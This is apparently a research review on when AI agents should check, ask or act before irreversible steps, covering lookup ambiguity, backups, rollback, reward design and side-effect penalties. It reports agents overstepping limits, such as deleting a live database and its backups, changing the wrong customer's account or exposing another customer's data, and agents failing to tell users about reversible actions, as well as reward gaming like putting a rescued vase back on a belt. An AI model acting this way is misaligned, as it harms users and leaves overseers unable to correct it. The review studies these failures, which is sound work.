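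Zhao and colleagues prove this for any agent, however capable. If the lookups differ slightly between the two cases, the agent's rate of acting can differ by no more than the statistical distance between the results it sees. A more cautious prompt doesn't remove this limit, because it lowers both rates together. In their tests, telling agents to do only what the user authorised made them act less, but when the search showed only the first match, no agent's rate differed by more than 9 points between cases with one matching record and cases with two.

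Suppose a second matching record exists in 10% of cases and the search never shows it. If an agent always acts, and is right half the time when there are two records, it will choose the wrong one in about 5% of all cases. An agent that always asks avoids these mistakes, but 90% of its questions are unnecessary. An agent that can see how many records match can ask only in the 10% of cases where there are two.

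The look-or-ask standard requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second record is, which can paralyze it. With a 5% chance of a mistake that would lose 40, a question is worth asking if asking it would lose less than 2. If a second record turned up only once in a thousand cases, the limit would be 0.02, and hardly any question would be worth a user's time, but the standard would still require one. The standard works best when a lookup can settle the claim, because the agent can then follow it with almost no effort.

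Zhao and colleagues tested this with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode and compared four ways of finding an account. These results are for 13 earlier agents and a customer who could give a street address if asked. They are averaged over the two possible orders of the customers in the database.

| What the lookup does | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
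|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with part of the street address hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns nothing until the customer gives the right street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With only one such customer in the database, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks. The zeros in the last row follow from the design, since the agent never receives the other customer's details. The extra question did not lower the completion rate, which is the more important result. Showing every match prevented most of the wrong changes but exposed private information. Partly hiding the address didn't solve this, because agents usually read out the other customer's street name when they asked which account was right.

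Two of the newest models also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five when the first-match lookup returned the other customer. They made 14 changes after questioning the account, but ten of those followed an answer that didn't distinguish between the two customers.

This exact problem is probably less common outside benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues sampled tools for real services. Of the tools that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate that more exist. But nearly all of them return at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would both appear.

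### When a backup is better than waiting

An agent that can reverse a mistake has less reason to avoid it. In the database example, deleting the original at once is worth 5, and waiting for the truth is worth 8 if the delay costs 1. Suppose a backup cuts the loss from a wrong deletion from 40 to 5. Deleting now is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

which beats waiting. The limit on what the agent should give up to learn the truth falls from 0.1 × 40 = 4 to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so only a very cheap check is still worthwhile.

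Making the backup must also take less than 0.5 off the payoff, which is its advantage over waiting. If it took off 1, deleting now would be worth 7.5 and the agent should wait instead. But the backup doesn't have to be perfect, since deleting now beats waiting as long as the remaining loss is below 10.

The backup's reliability matters more. If restoring it works with probability r, and the full loss of 40 applies when it fails, deleting now is worth 5 + 3.5r. This exceeds the 8 from waiting to check only if r is above about 0.86, so an agent whose restores fail more often than about one time in seven should wait and check. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the database also deleted the backups available to the company. Other backups recover only part of what was lost. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes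 a case from July in which this happened after Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test one.

Unlike waiting, a backup doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own uncertainty. If an overconfident agent skips a worthwhile check, having a backup raises the value of its deletion from 5 to 8.5. Agents often settle on a wrong reading and stay confident in it, so having the surrounding software make backups automatically may be more useful than instructing the agent to be careful.

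The calculation also holds only if someone notices the mistake while the backup still exists. If the missing records matter only at the end of the year and the archive lasts a month, the backup doesn't help. A developer should decide how long to keep the archive based on how long mistakes usually take to surface.

### Changing course partway through

Undo is also useful when the user changes the request during a run. Zhai and colleagues study an agent that keeps working while the user can send revisions at any time. They separate the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which may be harder to restore. For each past action that conflicts with the new request, the consequence depends on its class:

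- An action that changed nothing needs no repair.
- An exactly reversible action costs whatever it takes to reverse it.
- A compensable action brings an unavoidable loss.
- A final action makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full.

The irreversibility cost principle follows almost directly from the definitions, but in practice it means that a better model can't reduce the losses from an irreversible action once the action has happened. The developer has to provide tools that are easier to reverse, or the agent has to leave its irreversible steps until late in the run.

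Zhai and colleagues also claim that the share of a task's tools that are hard to reverse sets a minimum for the number of costly actions in a run. This doesn't follow, because an agent may use some tools far more often than others, and not every costly action conflicts with a revision. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21.5% of the tools are in the final class, whereas Claude judged only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample to be irreversible. The samples differ, but the gap shows how little we can learn about what an agent does from a list of tools.

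Zhai and colleagues handle revisions with a method called the Revision Absorber. It finds the earliest compensable or final action that conflicts with the new request. It then goes back to the point just before that action, reversing or compensating for everything after that point where possible, and makes a new plan. They prove that going back to this point takes the least work, provided that going back further never takes less.

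However, the proof compares only points in the run. If an agent books the wrong restaurant and then the right hotel, this method cancels both, when cancelling only the restaurant would often be better. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar case with linked projects, where resetting everything fixes the faulty part but makes the agent repeat good work it had already finished.

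The test, StreamBench, has three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. In each run, the user sends a revision that contradicts a compensable action the agent has already taken, for instance by asking for an outdoor barbecue instead of an indoor dinner. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 5. These are the figures for DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs per method.

| Method | Quality | Steps discarded | Actions reversed or compensated |
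|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accept the revision, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

The Absorber did about as well as a full restart and threw away far less work, but it used about 17% more tokens. Its main benefit is probably that it reversed fewer actions in the simulated world, which in a real one would mean fewer cancelled bookings and confusing corrections.

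Undoing the conflicting action wasn't always necessary. When the user only added a requirement, the agent that undid nothing scored slightly higher than the Absorber. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, the Absorber's overall advantage over undoing nothing almost disappeared. No method that learned of the revision late scored close to an agent that knew it from the start, so asking early can still help more than undoing well. The tools were simulated and the models are old by late-2026 standards, so results with real services may differ.

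### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores only what the agent's tools can reach. If an agent shows a customer someone else's address, restoring the database won't make the customer forget it. It also won't reverse a payment that has settled or undo what someone did in response to a message.

A rollback can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program, acting as the agent, edit a file that a second person then changed. Restoring the old file to undo the agent's edit erased the later change every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program left the file as it was for someone to resolve the conflict. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone else had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had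 before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have passed.

Even commands designed to undo something can fail. In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, the usual way to take back a saved change failed to restore a merge that was still in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. It recovered nothing from a more elaborate editor in any of the three browsers. An agent should therefore rely on an undo only if someone has tested it under similar conditions.

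Restoring the agent's history without restoring the world creates a different problem. Long runs often exceed what a model can read at once, so the surrounding software shortens the history and may remove or correct old mistakes in the process. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points, each just after the agent had saved a wrong value. They changed only the history, left the wrong value in place, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

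With the history unchanged, the models got 50% of the next few values right. This fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value. It rose to 66% when they left the mistake visible and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value. With a note of the same length but no useful content, it was 51%. The rewritten history and the correcting note both gave the model the correct value, but the rewritten history also implied that the job was done. They also differ in other ways, such as who appears to have written them, so the cause isn't certain.

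A second experiment also varied the database itself. After an agent changed it, the researchers either kept or reversed the change, and independently made the history show success or failure. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

| | Change reversed | Change still in place |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |

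A history that matched the database gave better results in both columns. The bottom right cell is especially worrying for payments and orders. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs when the history falsely reported failure, compared with 4% when it correctly reported success. The failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, so a vaguer message might have done less harm.

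These results matter for the Revision Absorber, which cuts the agent's history back to the point before the conflict. This should be safe when it has also restored the world to that point. If a payment has already gone through, the agent needs to keep a record of it, or it may plan as if the money were still there.

Agents can be more likely to take an action when they can undo it. Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier agents that their action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often. That would be reasonable if they had then told the user about the second matching record, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count told the user in at most half of those runs. A user who isn't told may not learn that there is anything to undo until it is too late. Developers could have the tool notify the user after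 each reversible action instead of relying on the agent to do so.

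## Training agents to look before they commit

Backups and checks limit the damage a hasty agent can do, but they don't change how it behaves. Developers can try to do that with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. What the agent learns about checking and asking depends on how the developer scores each attempt.

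### What a reward for success teaches

The simplest reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Every action in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Suppose the database agent makes four attempts at a migration, with a copying program that sometimes skips records:

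| What the agent did | Reward | Advantage of every action |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the copy, found no fault, deleted the original | 1 | +1 |
| Deleted without looking, and the copy was complete | 1 | +1 |
| Deleted without looking, and the copy was incomplete | 0 | −1 |
| Checked, found a fault, copied again, then ran out of time | 0 | −1 |

The lucky deletion gets as much credit as the careful one, and training discourages the check that found a real fault. Luck averages out over many attempts, so the reward should eventually favour checks that raise the success rate, but this can take a long time. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that working out which actions deserve the credit gets harder as runs get longer.

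If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened to 76% of groups early in training when Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, worked on τ²-bench, a set of long customer service tasks. Each group had five attempts at a task, and if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all five fail 77% of the time.

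A reward for success also gives a harmful mistake and holding back the same score, 0. The database agent would delete the original even if it were 95% sure the copy was incomplete, because a 5% chance of scoring 1 is better than a certain 0. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) deals with part of this problem by including tasks on which the agent should do nothing, and giving it a reward of 1 if it makes no tool calls.

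### Setting the price of a check

Rewarding only success gives the agent no reason to stop checking, so developers often subtract a penalty for each step. The database agent's imperfect checks were worth 3, 0.81 and 0.21 in turn, as long as each came back clean. A fourth would be worth 0.05, a fifth 0.013, and so on. If training works perfectly, the agent learns to keep checking for as long as the next check is worth more than the penalty. The table assumes that the true loss from each check is 0.5.

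| Penalty per check in training | Clean checks before deleting | Real expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0 | No limit | Below zero by the 20th check |

The best penalty for a check equals the time and other resources the check uses. If the developer sets it higher, for instance to keep runs short, the agent learns to commit too early. If it is too low, the agent keeps checking long after it should have acted.

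*ASTRA* (2026) describes both failures in real training. When the reward counted only how many sub-tasks the agent solved, runs grew longer until training collapsed. When it measured only the share of the agent's tool calls that were useful, the agent soon made very few. A reward that combined the two kept run length stable.

A penalty can also stop an agent from exploring. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested small neural networks, not language models, on a game in which the player has to find a hidden path. Each step off the path subtracted 1/128 from the reward. This didn't change the best possible score, since a perfect player never leaves the path, but the success rate fell to zero. The agents learned to wander around squares they knew were safe until time ran out. Adding a bonus for novelty brought the success rate back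 to between 55% and 60%, about what it was without the penalty. The same kind of penalty didn't cause this problem in a game with no safe place to wait. So a developer who penalises steps needs to check whether the agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful.

Some methods penalise only excess steps. *Synthesize and Reward* allows 1.5 times as many calls as the reference solution, so an agent can make six calls on a four-call task without penalty. *SAAS* (2026) penalises searches only when the final answer is correct. On questions that need searching, it allows as many searches as the shortest correct attempt used. But that attempt may have been lucky. If the agent guesses correctly after one search in one attempt, it loses reward in other attempts for using a second search to confirm the answer.

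*JET* (2026) has a similar problem with hindsight. It makes an agent answer after every tool call and counts all calls after the earliest best-scoring answer as unnecessary. On questions about code, answers stopped improving before agents stopped looking, which suggests that some calls were wasted. But an agent doesn't know that its answer won't improve, so some of those later calls may have been reasonable.

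### Calibrate-Then-Act

The developer can state the cost of a check in the prompt, but the agent also needs to know how likely it is to be right without checking, and models are poor at judging that. In Calibrate-Then-Act, Ding and colleagues estimate it separately:

1. Estimate the agent's uncertainty from its stated confidence or from earlier tasks.
2. Put the estimate in the prompt, together with the cost of each check.
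3. If further training is possible, use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success, multiplied by a discount for each check.

For factual questions, Qwen3-8B gave a confidence estimate, which isotonic regression corrected by fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. If the model is right 30% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, the corrected figure is 30%. The correction reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.029. Since the model could answer fewer than a quarter of the questions from memory, most of the original error must have been overconfidence.

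The agent should look up a source if

γ × p(right after looking) > p(right from memory)

where γ is the discount for looking. If looking gives the right answer 58% of the time and halves the reward, the agent should look only when its chance of being right from memory is below 29%.

| Agent | Looked up a source | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no estimate | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
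| Reasoning, no estimate | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Reasoning with the estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Reasoning accounted for most of the improvement. The estimate added only 0.010, but it made the agent respond more to the penalty for looking. Ding and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on this task.

They did use it on the second task, where the agent has to load a data file and answer a question about it. The agent doesn't know which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses or whether to skip a header row, but the file's name gives hints, such as "_eu" or "_tab". The agent can test a feature or run its code with a guess, and each action reduces the reward by a discount factor. A small separate model learned to predict the format from the name. It was right about 67% of the time for each feature, which was roughly the best possible because the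 researchers had chosen the formats partly at random.

Suppose a test and a run each multiply the reward by 0.8. Testing all three features and then running the code is worth 0.8⁴ = 0.41. Running it first with the likeliest format is worth 0.8 if the guess is right. If it is wrong and the agent then tests everything and runs the code again, the reward is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Guessing first is therefore better if the whole guess has more than a 17% chance of being right. If a run is as expensive as four tests, the threshold rises to 38%. With 67% accuracy on each feature and independent errors, the whole guess is right 30% of the time, so the agent should guess in the first case and test in the second. (This ignores plans that test only some of the features.)

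Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same discounted reward but no estimate, raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. However, the agent learned to test first every time, regardless of the prices. Training with the estimate reached 0.268, and that agent adapted to the prices. The table compares training with the estimate to three alternatives, and † marks a statistically significant difference.

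| Cost of a run, in tests | Gain over ordinary training | Gain over always testing everything first | Gain over always trying the likeliest format first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.022† | +0.085† | +0.015 |
| 1 | +0.012† | +0.051† | +0.006 |
| 2 | +0.003 | +0.017† | +0.015 |
| 4 | −0.001 | −0.002 | +0.029† |

The gain over ordinary training disappears when runs are expensive, because always testing first then works well. A developer who knew the relative cost could do about as well as the trained agent by choosing one of the two fixed rules. The method should help more when costs vary from task to task, since neither rule did well at every cost ratio.

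A poor estimate can be worse than none. When Ding and colleagues corrupted 40% of the predictions, the average reward fell to 0.251, the same as when the estimate gave every option equal probability. Both rewards are below the 0.259 from ordinary training, although they describe the method as robust to moderate errors. When the estimate put 95% confidence on a wrong option, the reward fell to 0.203 and the agent ran its code an average of 2.26 times instead of 1.46.

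The discounted reward is hard to game because checking alone never increases it. But it is 0 for any wrong answer, however harmful, so a developer training an agent that deletes data would also need to subtract the loss caused by a wrong deletion.

### Paying for information

Other methods reward each step for what the agent learns from it. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), earlier work measured this by how much a turn changes the probability that the agent's own model gives to the right answer. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen copy of a model instead, so the agent can't raise its reward by changing its own predictions. The reward for reading a piece of evidence is

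log p(right answer, after reading) − log p(right answer, before reading)

A document that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of log 2.5, or about 0.92. An irrelevant document gives roughly zero reward, and a misleading one gives a negative reward. The sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last probabilities, so spreading the same evidence over more turns doesn't change the total. This part of the reward therefore gives the agent no reason to finish quickly.

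*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) warns that such probabilities may be unreliable. It has a model write an answer after every search and rewards improvement in the answer's quality. For conversations, *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) counts the new pieces of information that each question brings out, up to a cap, and adds an estimate of where the conversation is heading. The cap keeps one broad question from dominating training, and a question that brings out nothing new counts as a wasted turn.

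Kong and colleagues don't need to know the right answer to calculate their information reward. They reward a question if the reply changes what the agent does next. After each reply, the training program takes the agent's next action and calculates its probability twice, once with the reply in the history and once with "No information found" in its place. The reward is the average difference per token:

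r = (1/L) × Σ [log p(yₖ | history, reply) − log p(yₖ | history, placeholder)]

Here L is the number of tokens in the action, and each probability also takes the action's earlier tokens into account. Suppose the agent asks where a flight should leave from, and the user says Oslo. That reply makes the otherwise unlikely word "Oslo" likely in the next search, so the question earns credit even if the booking later fails.

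Training adds this to the reward for success and gives it the most weight when all attempts at a task had the same outcome. Across three sets of tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose to 0.455, compared with 0.410 for the best other training method. Qwen3-4B reached 0.481, compared with 0.416. Both models also did better with this training than with the other methods on three kinds of task left out of training.

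The main weakness is that a reply can change the agent's next action for the worse. An agent could, in principle, ask the user for a random word, repeat it back and earn a high reward. When Kong and colleagues removed the reward for success, Qwen3-4B's score fell to 0.319, slightly below the 0.326 it reached without training. They prove that an agent must gather a minimum amount of information to reliably identify what a user wants, but an agent can gather plenty and still fail.

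They also checked for gaming of the information reward. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were vague, open-ended ones. Longer replies earned only slightly more. When the weight on information stayed fixed, vague questions became much more common and conversations grew longer, so reducing that weight when attempts differ in success seems to matter. During training, the highest rewards moved to the first few turns, which fits the evidence that early answers are worth most.

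All the users were simulated, mostly by GPT-4o-mini. The trained agent did no worse with GPT-4.1 as the user, but neither simulation shows how much needless questions would bother a real person.

### Learning which questions to ask

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask for useful information that the user can provide. They took real bug reports and had GPT-5 remove certain kinds of information, such as error messages or the steps to reproduce the bug. This lowered a coding agent's success rate on 700 tasks from 43.8% to 23.7%.

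To estimate how much each kind of information mattered, they trained a predictor of success and calculated Shapley values, which average an item's contribution to a result over every order in which the items could be added. Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098), while the expected behaviour had a lower value (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. These figures are averages of absolute values, so they show how strongly each kind of information affects the prediction but not whether it helps.

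Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that people most often leave out less important information. In their text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of vague reports and error information from 33%, but in their table the two figures are swapped. If the table is right, the most valuable information is missing most often, and the argument fails.

They count a question as answerable if the full report contains the answer and the incomplete one doesn't. Users can usually share an error message, for instance, but few know the order in which a program's internal components run. The reward is the average of four scores:

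- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer.
- Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions, including those asked about other reports.
- Answerability is the share that the user could answer.
- Relevance is the average importance of the information requested, based on the Shapley values.

A set of questions is rewarded at each stage only if it passed the one before. This order makes the reward harder to game. Without the first stage, the model turns facts from the report into questions, which are easy to answer but add nothing new. Without the second, it learns generic questions that suit almost any report.

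They tested the result on 250 incomplete tasks. The same coding agent did all the repairs, and GPT-5 played the user.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
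| Trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| No questions, full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model performed about as well as GPT-5, solving three more tasks, and asked 41% fewer questions. It asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

Answerability and relevance don't fully explain success. The model trained only on examples wrote questions that scored about as well as GPT-5's on both, yet they hardly helped, probably because it asked too few, only 1.5 per task. The reward does little to prevent this because all four scores are averages over the questions asked, so one excellent question earns as much as three. The reward also doesn't measure whether the task gets solved, since running the coding agent for every set of questions would take too long. Nor does it account for the user's time, so the model has no way to ask fewer questions when the user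 is busy.

The training and test reports came from different software projects, which is some evidence that the skill transfers. But the model asks all its questions before any work starts, so these results don't cover questions that arise later.

### Practising exploration

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies early commitment in a much simpler setting, where a model chooses among ten buttons with different average payoffs 50 times in a row. The larger Gemma 2 models, from Google, tried only about 65% of the buttons and rarely tried a new one after the first ten choices. When told to calculate upper confidence bounds, the largest model identified the right button 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

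Reinforcement learning on the payoffs increased the smallest model's coverage of the buttons by 12%. Adding a bonus of 1 for each button the model hadn't tried raised coverage from 50% to 70%. An agent can collect this bonus only once per button, but it is still rewarded for trying every button. The bonus is therefore sensible when all ten buttons are harmless, but dangerous if one of them deletes a database.

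Newer work uses environments with rooms, tools and hidden rules, where ordinary training can make exploration worse. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap: Autonomous Exploration for LLM Agents* (unrelated to Althoubi's paper on checking commands), measure how much of an environment an agent discovers. A program takes a list of checkpoints from the simulator: places to visit, objects to find and actions that work there. Coverage is

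checkpoints reached / total checkpoints

An agent that finds 12 of 40 checkpoints scores 30%. The program checks this by matching text, so no model has to judge the result.

Ye and colleagues gave agents up to 100 steps to explore three simulated environments without a task. After reinforcement learning on task success, the share of checkpoints covered fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. One trained agent looked at a bedroom and declared itself finished after a single step. With the buttons, trying something new could help within the same run, but an agent rewarded only for finishing familiar tasks can do well by memorising what usually works.

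Their remedy mixes two kinds of practice. In each batch, five attempts at ordinary tasks, rewarded for success, accompany every attempt at free exploration, rewarded for coverage. At test time, the agent either starts the task directly or first explores and writes notes for itself. These are average success rates for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Starts directly | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
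| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration, 5:1 | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The mixed training helped even when the agent started tasks directly, without exploring first. Among failed runs of this kind, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%. The mixing ratio matters, though. On household tasks started directly, a 5:1 ratio gave 90.5% success, compared with 84.6% for training on tasks alone and 79.5% for a 1:5 ratio. After the 1:5 training, exploring first reduced success to 73.2%.

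Shallow exploration can be worse than none, because the agent then relies on incomplete notes. An untrained model did worse with notes from ten steps of exploration than with no notes. Agents given mixed training held up better when the researchers moved objects, added distracting ones or changed the rules for using objects.

The comparison favors agents that explore first, because they get extra steps that don't count against them. The coverage reward counts an action as discovered only when the agent performs it successfully, so an agent trained this way on a real system could earn reward for irreversible actions such as deleting a file or sending an email. Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls and human oversight for important actions. Developers should probably also restrict this training to environments they can reset.

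*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a small penalty instead of a reward for coverage. With a penalty 1/40 the size of the success reward, the agent saw fewer repeated observations and explored more widely, and its success rate began to rise after 50 training steps. An agent has less incentive to game a penalty because it can avoid the penalty but can't accumulate reward from it.

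Larger models may need less of this training. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without it, and its notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 points. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026.

### When the price changes

An agent that learns when to ask a person for help under one fee can ask at the wrong time if the fee changes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many failed searches an agent should accept before asking. In one example, it should ask immediately if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failure if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. An agent that learned when to ask at a fee of 3 would ask five searches too early at a fee of 60. When the fee is small, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits for the reply.

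The delay caused by asking for help can also change from hour to hour. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), agents hand difficult cases to human experts who have a queue. Each new case adds to the queue, so the agent should hand over only if its expected loss exceeds a threshold that depends on how many cases are already waiting. An agent can't learn this from a simulated user who always answers immediately.

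An agent that can hand over to a stronger model later in a run has to decide again at every step whether to do so. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as a stopping problem in which the agent either hands over or continues. By continuing, the agent may learn whether it needs help, but as Lin and colleagues point out, it may also take an irreversible action in the meantime. A reward based only on the number of handovers would not account for that risk.

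Developers could use people's preferences to estimate how much to penalize an agent's extra steps. *RideWay* (2026) does this for a benchmark by comparing pairs of successful runs and fitting separate penalties for an extra tool call and an extra turn with the user. This is better than guessing one penalty for both. But because *RideWay* compares only successful runs, it can't show how many extra steps people would accept to prevent a failure.

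Of the training methods above, Calibrate-Then-Act is the best suited to changing costs, because the agent reads them in its prompt. But Ding and colleagues tested it only on the four cost ratios they used in training, so they haven't shown that it can handle others.

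## Rewards that keep future options reachable, and whose options they protect

The rewards described so far require a developer to specify what to reward or penalise, such as a wrong deletion or an extra search, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent might break. Another approach is to penalise the agent for losing options of any kind. Unlike quasi-option value, this doesn't require forecasting what the agent might learn later.

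Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase that nobody mentioned. At every step they subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the options lost, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A robot told to make an omelette can still break eggs if the omelette is worth more than the penalty, whereas a strict ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from breaking any.

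### Counting what the agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues' measure is relative reachability. When actions have predictable results, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x, y) = γᴺ

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can't get to y at all, the reachability is 0. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

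d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states.

Suppose a robot can take any of three routes across a small grid. One short route goes through a vase and breaks it. Another pushes a box into a corner, where it will stay. A longer route pushes the box to an open square, and the robot can push it back later. The box can stand on four squares, including the corner, and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes eight arrangements, all of them reachable at the start. To keep the sums simple, we ignore the robot's own position and set γ to 1, so that only permanent losses count.

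| What the robot does | Arrangements still reachable | Can restore the start | Relative reachability penalty | Average loss over random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the longer route | 8 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | 4 | No | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Pushes the box into the corner | 2 | No | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Does both | 1 | No | 0.88 | 0.39 |

If the short route earns 10, the longer one earns 9, and the penalty applies once, the robot takes the longer route when β is above 2.

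A simpler penalty, applied when the robot can't return to the start, would be the same in the last three rows, so a robot that had already broken the vase would have no reason to spare the box. Krakovna and colleagues saw this problem in a grid where even the careful route is irreversible, because the robot ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner, while those with relative reachability took the careful route.

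The measure is crude, though. Pushing the box into the corner gets a higher penalty than breaking the vase only because a box can stand in more places, even if the vase is an heirloom. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people care about them.

### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure options by how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty for action a in state s is

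penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after the action. They divide this by the total the agent could collect for all the goals after doing nothing, multiply it by a weight λ, and subtract it from the task reward.

The goals can be random. The last column of the table above assumes that each goal assigns every arrangement a random value between 0 and 1, and that the agent ends up in the best arrangement it can reach. The best of n such values averages n/(n + 1), so breaking the vase lowers the average from 8/9 to 4/5. This gives the same ranking as relative reachability, even though nobody wrote a goal about vases or boxes. In Turner and colleagues' grids, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

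Too large a penalty keeps the agent from finishing its task. In these grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and the scaled penalty was 1. With that penalty weighted by λ, finishing a task worth 1 earned 1 − λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

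### Side effects of the baseline

The choice of baseline can give the agent new reasons to misbehave:

| Baseline | The penalty compares the current state with | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes made by others |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent ignores delayed damage |

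Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first problem in an environment where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. Agents penalised for losing options they had at the start therefore took the sushi off the belt. A database agent penalised the same way might restore records that a colleague had deliberately deleted.

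In another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the penalty keeps growing while the vase is intact. Several versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it compares each action only once with doing nothing. But this single comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and after that it will break whatever the agent does. The usual correction is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, both with and without its last action.

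Doing nothing isn't always a sensible standard either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

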